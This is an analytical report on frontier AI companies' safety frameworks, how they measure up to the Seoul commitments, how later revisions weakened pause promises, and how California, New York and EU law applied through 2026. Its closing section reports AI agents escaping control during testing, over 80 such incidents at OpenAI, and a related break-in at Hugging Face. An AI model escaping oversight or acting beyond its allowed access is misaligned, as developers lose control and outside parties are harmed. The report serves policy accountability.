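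The overall score of 54% in the last row belongs to an imaginary framework. The researchers took the highest score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria and averaged those scores with the usual weights. For governance, this framework includes G42's risk committee (90%), OpenAI's advisory group (90%) and Anthropic's executive in charge of risk (75%). It scores 75% on governance, while no real company scored above 49%.

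Good provisions are spread across the industry. A company that copied the highest-scoring version of each of the four parts, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, would score only about 38%. Copying the best provision for each criterion would raise the score to 54%. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that the researchers consider the leading developers.

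The 54% is good evidence that a company could write a stronger framework, since some company has already written each part. It is weaker evidence about what a company could carry out because, as the researchers acknowledge, a firm far from the frontier can easily promise a lot. The figure is also probably a little high, because taking the highest of twelve scores 65 times tends to select marks that were too generous.

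G42's third place needs similar caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers disclose this, and readers can use the published reasons to check G42's marks, but a framework SaferAI helped write was likely to do well on SaferAI's idea of good risk management. Leaving G42 out would not change the median of 18%, but it would lower the combined score because G42 alone has the top mark on several criteria, including external audits.

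The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI got 75% for its commitments to disclose risk information, although it had released Grok 4 without a safety report that summer. A company with careful staff but few written commitments would score poorly.

### Which low scores break a promise

Because the study uses a different standard, a low score is not in itself a breach of the Seoul commitments. Some of the gaps are still breaches, or close to it:

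| What Stelling and colleagues found | Closest Seoul promise | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No company combines probability and severity in its acceptable risk | II, set thresholds | No |
| Almost no company describes outside advice on how much risk to accept | II, input from trusted actors | Possibly, unless the advice is unpublished |
| Seven scored 10% or less on how often they test | II, monitor how close models are | Only if they do not monitor at all |
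| No company proves that its safeguards are sufficient | III, explain how safeguards will be chosen | No |
| Eight scored 25% or less on halting development | IV, stop if safeguards fail | Yes, where the framework has no commitment to stop |
| Six scored 10% or less on monitoring safeguards | V, monitor whether safeguards are adequate | Yes, where the framework has no process |
| Seven scored 10% or less on who owns each risk | VI, assign roles and responsibilities | Yes, where the framework names nobody |
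| Eight have no executive risk officer, and seven have no internal audit | VI, assign roles and responsibilities | No |
| No company promises to let outsiders publish freely | VIII, explain outsiders' role | No |

Paragraph II also calls for an explanation of how companies chose their thresholds, which Google and Meta both give. Google traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities that would be enough to cause it. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works out scenarios that could cause them. These methods do more to explain which abilities a company watches than why a particular level of risk is too high. Stelling and colleagues found the latter explanation missing almost everywhere.

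Some frameworks name a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's version 2.2 lists hacking as a capability that needs investigation but sets no threshold, because Anthropic thought the right level was unclear. Google's version 3.0 has illustrative levels for models that might undermine human control but attaches no rule on acceptable risk to them. Admitting uncertainty is better than inventing a threshold, but the companies still haven't fulfilled the promise in paragraph II for those dangers.

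The frameworks are stronger on safeguards. Amazon's has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards the company uses, and scored 74% for security measures. xAI and Naver scored zero. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which doesn't explain how it will identify and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, as companies should under paragraph III.

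OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be enough for its most dangerous category of models, and its framework calls for halting development until it has. This is a sensible way to handle paragraph III, because the company does not need to specify those safeguards in advance if it has agreed to stop until it can. Stelling and colleagues gave its halting policy only 50%, partly because the policy does not address withdrawing a model that is already in use.

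The clauses about competitors are harder to reconcile with the Seoul text. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's top threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

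Paragraph IV has no exception for what competitors do. Meta could still argue that it kept to the text, because paragraph II lets a company define its own thresholds and Meta's comparison with other models is part of the threshold. Anthropic's clause is more of a problem. It would leave the threshold where it was and relax the safeguards for a model that had crossed it. As the study notes, the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That may be a good reason to change the commitment, but the signatories did not write it into the Seoul text. (Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause on its own.)

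Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, making it one of the strongest parts of the frameworks. They are much less clear about who is accountable for a particular risk. Microsoft gives that authority to designated senior executives, while Google refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group in detail, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group. This is a weakness in the design but does not breach paragraph VI, which requires companies to assign roles but not to give anyone a veto.

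Companies offer less on outside checks of whether they follow their own frameworks than on any other task that paragraph VIII lists for outsiders. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic's version 2.2 provides for a review roughly once a year, limited to whether the company followed its procedures. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% on outside audit and review. Vague references to outside expertise don't make clear whether anyone outside the company checks compliance at all.

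Judging by the contents of their frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI complied in substance with the promise to publish one, although their thresholds are often hard to check. Amazon did too, but its framework commits it only to holding back deployment, not to stopping development. Magic's framework is thinner, and the company calls its thresholds illustrative, but that is acceptable for a company that had not yet built a frontier model. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia complied in name only. xAI falls between the two groups because it has checkable thresholds but no firm process for responding to a breach.

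### Why the Future of Life Institute ranks them differently

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also grades safety frameworks, as one of six subjects. Its panel has seven experts, although not all of them grade every subject. Each reviewer gives a company's framework one letter grade, based on four indicators. A company's final grade is the average of its six subject grades.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute | Same version of the framework? |
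|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | C- | No |
| Google | 20% | C | No |
| xAI | 16% | D | Yes |

The institute also graded four companies that have no framework. Mistral and DeepSeek got an F, while Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud got a D-.

Both assessments put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of these five, but they are not independent. The institute took its four indicators from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, and the panel only did the grading. If SaferAI's list of good practices omits something important, both assessments will probably miss it.

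The rankings disagree about Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by less than one percentage point because its framework has more explicit scenarios for how harm could happen and firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising two of Google's marks from 25% to 50% would roughly close the gap. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference from other rankings to the broader evidence those rankings use, such as safety research and model reports. This explains why AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5% overall, but not the institute's framework grade, which is supposed to cover only the frameworks.

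A more likely explanation is that the panel read newer documents and weighed their faults differently. It assessed version 3.1 of Google's framework and Meta's framework, both from April 2026. Reviewers praised Google for matching its security measures to RAND's security levels. They liked Meta's analysis of threats but thought it inadequate on chemical and biological risks, and one complained of undisclosed thresholds. The panel preferred Google even though it also criticised the company for unclear decision-making authority.

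The grades are also on different scales. Anthropic's B- can't be compared directly with the 34%, because only the 34% comes from a comparison with nuclear power stations. Neither grade measures compliance, and several of the panel's complaints, such as the lack of independent audits, concern things that the Seoul text does not require.

Assessors also have to decide which documents count as a company's framework, and Anthropic now has two. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the institute assessed has no threshold for hacking. Its Frontier Compliance Framework has two levels for hacking and defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures close to those in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Stelling and colleagues scored only an earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive, while the institute's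 reviewers had both documents. If the second document counts, Anthropic has a hacking threshold to show for the Seoul promise to set thresholds for severe risks. However, the index describes the lower level as "meaningful assistance", which is no easier to test than "meaningful uplift".

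## How companies later changed their frameworks

The frameworks described above were mostly those in force in 2025. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic, Meta and Google replaced theirs between February and April 2026. Each company presented its new version as an improvement, and in some respects each was. But all four also changed what they had written about stopping work on a model that is too dangerous. The promise to stop such work is the strongest in the Seoul text.

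### What the Seoul text lets companies change

The Seoul signatories may change their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons for them. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, this applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, so the text, read literally, would let a company drop that promise as long as it explained why.

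On a narrower reading, a company can change how it keeps the promise, for example by choosing different safeguards, but must still keep it. This reading better fits the purpose of paragraph IV, since a promise about an extreme case is of little use if a company can withdraw it as that case approaches. The literal reading is closer to the wording, though. An auditor can avoid choosing between them by judging separately whether the company disclosed and explained each revision and whether the revised framework still contains the promise.

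### How to audit a revision

The audit starts with the full text of both versions of the framework, because announcements tend to focus on what is new. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. The auditor then finds the passage on what the company does if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and compares the verbs ("will", "would" or "may"), the exceptions, and whether the rule covers development as well as release.

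Next, the auditor looks for a reason for that particular change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which is a reason to rewrite a framework but does not explain the change to any particular clause. Finally, the auditor checks whether the new text still requires the company to stop if no safeguard is good enough.

Changelogs help, but they can't replace the comparison. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and its changelog gives the purpose as "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers cannot tell from this which way the threshold moved:

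- Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.
- Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), weapons comparable to COVID-19 are enough, but the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world.

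The required harm went down and the required ability apparently went up.

xAI's removal of hacking thresholds is a clearer case of weakening. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found these thresholds missing from the company's final framework. xAI's view that its models were less capable than human professionals may be a reason to think they were safe, but it does not explain why the company removed thresholds that Grok 4 had already exceeded.

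### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

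Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic no longer has to stop at one until it meets the recommended standard of safety. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

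Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps that sentence. An appendix contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
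- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that worried Anthropic, a close race with a careless rival. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger either one. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. In the appendix, it adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is weaker than a commitment to pause.

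Anthropic has also changed its test for proceeding with a model. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments allows further work only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to proceed, and the company publishes a risk report explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic could therefore release a model whose risk exceeds a threshold because it judged the benefits to be greater. If the decision depends heavily on how risky other companies' models already are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

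In other ways the policy became stronger. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover some models that it uses only internally, which the White House commitment on model reports does not cover. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. It also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when it thinks its own contribution to the total risk is small.

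Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms.

Anthropic also changed its definition of "highly capable". In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, the definition applies when Anthropic either has models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or observes or expects a doubling of progress for reasons plausibly linked to automation. Anthropic explained that it would not count cases where AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. The new definition also changes when Anthropic's framework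 requires an outside review or a delay.

Anthropic stopped promising unilateral pauses, and it complied in substance with its duty to disclose and explain that decision. Its current framework complies only nominally with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, because it sets out a process for dangerous models but lacks a general commitment to stop.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, removed the "low" and "medium" levels on the grounds that they played no practical part in the work. Under this version, OpenAI can release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This isn't necessarily a looser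 rule, since High describes what a model can do, not the risk that remains after safeguards.

Of the four current frameworks, OpenAI's contains the clearest promise to stop. At the top rating, Critical, in any of the three tracked categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

But OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause is stricter than that. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Paragraph IV has no such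 exception, and the last condition is easy to meet if the rival is careless.

OpenAI soon had to apply the rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It tightened security, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. The announcement allowed development to continue under these controls.

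Whether that kept OpenAI's written promise depends on what the controls were. If they met the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified what it needed and could continue development. If they did not, OpenAI should have halted development, provided that a model counts as Critical when OpenAI cannot rule out Critical abilities. The announcement does not establish whether the controls met the standard or whether such a model counts as Critical, so the verdict for this episode is "not shown".

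Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Paragraph II of the Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds, so these changes are easier to reconcile with it than the exception for rivals is.

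The same revision made AI self-improvement a separate category. It also required that, once a model's hacking ability reached High, safeguards against misaligned models be in place before large-scale internal use. An outside comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the treatment of misalignment "much better" than before. It also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

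### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google weakened its promise to stop in two steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (17 May 2024) said that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols to make sure that no model became dangerous without protection. Google could choose the other protocols, so even this version did not firmly commit it to pausing.

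Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published on 4 February 2025, changed "would" to "may" in describing the company's response, which now "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google published it six days before the Paris deadline for the Seoul promise, so the weaker version was already in place when the promise fell due.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) has no such clause in its section on responding to dangerous models. Google instead sets conditions under which it considers a risk acceptable. This preserves much of the promise for release, because Google generally cannot release a model until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk. However, that body can take into account what other companies' models can do and how well protected they are. If similar models have few safeguards, the framework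 treats the risk added by Google's release as "likely low".

Little of the promise about development remains. Before developing a model further, Google requires adequate security for the weights but not safeguards against misuse. Google can judge its security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. A company could follow this process and keep developing a model that it had no safe way to release.

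Later versions also removed the numbers from some thresholds. Version 1.0 gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, and version 2.0 gave a doubling of overall AI progress. Version 3.1 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". One hacking threshold in version 2.0 required a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more", while the current one requires "sufficient uplift". The Seoul text says it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and testers will find this harder without the numbers.

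Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google's framework as "our most comprehensive approach yet", and the framework did become broader. Version 3.1 covers harmful manipulation and high-risk internal uses. It adds a lower tier of warning levels for dangers that are significant but not severe, and recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section "thin".

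### Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta published its new framework on 8 April 2026, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". METR had counted Meta's earlier framework among the eight with conditions for halting development. The threshold table in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* now lists "Develop with Mitigations" as the measure for a model at the top level, Critical. Development may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table does not define.

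The text below the table is stricter. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and it acknowledges that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Meta therefore has to stop development if no safeguard works, as paragraph IV calls for. Readers who look only at the table could easily conclude that Meta had dropped this promise, especially since an earlier passage refers them to the table for a Critical model whose risks Meta cannot mitigate.

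Meta's earlier framework applied its top risk level, Critical, only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The level now also applies if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. But Meta promises to protect the weights of Critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to the less dangerous High level.

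Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. It promised to publish a safety report with each frontier release and, where appropriate, to give the authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. Meta describes the new version as more rigorous, which is fair for these additions but does not justify softening the heading on Critical models.

### The verdict of the Future of Life Institute

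In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached", and that some cited conditions tied to competitors. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns.

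The texts support the finding, but much more strongly for some companies than for others:

| Company | Earlier position | Later text | Is the paragraph IV promise still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" (May 2025) | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (February 2026) | Only under conditions tied to competitors |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium risk" (before April 2025) | "halt further development" at Critical (April 2025) | Yes, with an exception tied to competitors |
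| Google | "we would put on hold" (May 2024) | Release only at an "acceptable level" of risk (April 2026) | Partly for release, barely for development |
| Meta | Conditions for halting development (2025) | "Develop with Mitigations" (April 2026) | Yes, but the table obscures it |

"Voided" is a fair description of Anthropic's general promise to pause and close to fair for Google's promise to pause development, but it is too strong for OpenAI and Meta. In its main recommendations, the institute likewise urges Anthropic and Google, but not OpenAI or Meta, to reverse their retreat from pause commitments.

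### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main reason for changing its framework is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Google similarly argues in its framework that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them.

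This is a serious argument, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made the same promise in the Seoul commitments on the same day as Anthropic. If all of them had kept it, none would have had to stop while the others went ahead with equally dangerous models. Anthropic could reply that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and that several signatories never published a framework. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 of its framework that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of what other companies would do.

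OpenAI's exception responds to the same worry but gives up less. OpenAI's full safeguards apply unless it confirms that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, only OpenAI is still bound by its promise.

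Anthropic's second reason is that it could not specify thresholds and safeguards well enough in advance. Its changelog has good examples. In October 2024, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The Seoul text allows this sort of correction. But difficulty in defining a threshold is a reason to redefine it or leave a wider margin for error, and does little to justify weakening the measures required when a model crosses it.

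The companies can also point to measures they added, such as Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews. These measures help keep the promises on openness and the role of outsiders in paragraphs VII and VIII, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that outside reviews can expose weak arguments. They do not replace the commitment in paragraph IV, because a company can report that a model is too dangerous, publish a reviewer's objections and still go ahead with the model.

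## Whether the pledges changed what companies did

A company can keep a pledge by doing what it had already planned or what a law later required. Both count as successes in compliance scores, although the pledge caused neither. The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is the easiest to test for a real effect, because it had a deadline and most of the frameworks came out before any law required one.

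### Before and after the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge can account for at most eight of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, and Magic published its policy about seven months before it signed.

The best evidence that the pledge mattered is that six companies published their frameworks in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline at the Paris summit, although they had had almost nine months to do so. If each had been writing a framework for its own reasons, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The effect also seems to have ended with the deadline, since none of the signatories that had not published a framework by mid-March did so in the next nine months.

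The pledge had less effect on the frameworks' contents. Of the eight frameworks, only those from Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft complied in substance. So the pledge may have led four companies that had no framework to write a proper one. Even that could overstate its effect, because Meta and Microsoft might well have followed their three main rivals in publishing frameworks within a year or so anyway, especially with European rules on the way.

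However, a summit can affect companies before it opens. Google published its first framework four days before the signing, when it presumably knew what it would promise. The count of nine would not reflect any such effect.

The White House commitments had no deadline, so their effect is harder to see. One early result was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced five days after the first signing. But its members did not agree on what information to share until March 2025. Companies did best on promises that suited their commercial interests, such as describing what their models could do, roughly as one would expect if the commitments had changed little.

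The promise to red-team models did not necessarily slow a launch. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. According to a whistleblower, staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI could still count that week of testing as red-teaming under its pledge.

### Companies that never signed

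Another approach is to compare signatories with companies that didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies. Five of the seven that signed the Seoul commitments have a framework, while the two that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have none.

The difference between signers (71%) and non-signers (0%) is large, but it is based on only nine companies. If chance alone had decided which five had frameworks, both non-signers would have lacked one about one time in six. Without the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul, the comparison is two of four signers against neither of the two non-signers, a result chance would produce 40% of the time.

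A company's home country complicates the comparison even more. All five companies with frameworks are American, and the four without are Chinese or French. The index includes no American company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments, so it can't show what such a company would have done. Within China, signing made no visible difference. Zhipu signed and still has no framework, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an overall score of 0.88 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, compared with 0.87 for Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral, which also signed, came last with 0.33.

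Business models differ too. Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek are known for models that anyone can download, and a developer can't withdraw a model once other people have copies. A framework built around controlling access is therefore less useful to them. Meta is a partial counterexample, because it published its framework while it was still releasing its best models for download. A fair test of the pledges' effect would compare many similar companies, some that signed and some that didn't, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

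### The laws that followed

From 2025 the question becomes harder, because laws began to require some of what companies had promised.

| Law | Main duties | Who must comply | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Frontier developers, with the framework duty limited to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
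| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | Mainly frontier developers above the same revenue threshold | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of yearly sales |

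California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law turns the main Seoul promise into a duty by requiring large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (official summary, quoted by CalMatters). It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, 2025). Developers can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, or failing to comply with their own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis.

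The biggest change from Seoul is that, under California's SB 53, a company that ignored its framework in 2026 risked a fine, rather than just bad press as in 2025. But companies still write their own frameworks and can change them. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, summed up the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and don't violate it. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The Seoul promise to stop is therefore binding in California only if a company chooses to put it in its framework and keep it there.

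New York followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York could still become stricter than California, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). None of these provisions was in force by December 2026.

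The EU AI Act is binding, while its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still had to comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. No Chinese developer had signed by August.

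The code also allows a largely confidential framework, so Mistral could comply with it and still break its Seoul promise.

These laws explain much of what companies did in 2026 better than the pledges do. The Future of Life Institute links the new and fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to approaching American and European deadlines. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

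Content labels are similar. OpenAI opened its public tool for checking images less than three months before another California law, the AI Transparency Act, was due to require large providers to offer one. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the timing, but its voluntary promise had not led it to open the tool in almost three years.

### Whether the White House commitments have lapsed

The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that SB 53 met this condition in January 2026.

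That argument is weak. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law does not cover bug bounties, research on bias or the use of AI against cancer and climate change, and its framework requirement does not apply to companies below the revenue threshold.

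The commitments were also a deal with the federal government. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, so it probably had national regulations in mind. President Trump has instead tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would be odd if a state law had ended the federal commitments while the federal government was trying to get rid of such laws.

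The clause might also apply to each promise separately. In that case, the promise to publish model reports is the most likely to have lapsed, at least for the largest companies. But the White House text called for those reports to discuss fairness and bias, which a law about catastrophes does little to address. The commitments as a whole are still in effect, though only as a statement of intent.

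### Enforcement up to December 2026

In the first public test of SB 53, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, and the framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

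OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. According to Nolan, it said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

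The Midas Project has the better argument on one point, that a company should clarify an ambiguous rule before a release depends on its meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. But The Midas Project could not show that the model had long-range autonomy, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute also shows how a law based on companies' own frameworks could reward vague drafting, since a company is less likely to violate a rule that has no clear meaning.

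In California's biggest case so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with "its own internal policies". OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

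The state wants court orders and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI unless the court counts many violations, but Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. If he wins, companies may have to be more careful with all their public statements on safety, including voluntary ones.

California's investigation of OpenAI has already produced information that the pledges did not. Attorney General Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. According to the state's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The information may still be incomplete, because the complaint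 accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Bonta's office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want the court to halt further development, which goes well beyond either set of voluntary commitments.

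The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about the summer's break-ins. It was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

The Commission may have trouble making a case, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act would have the same gap as the White House promise on model reports, which covers only public releases.

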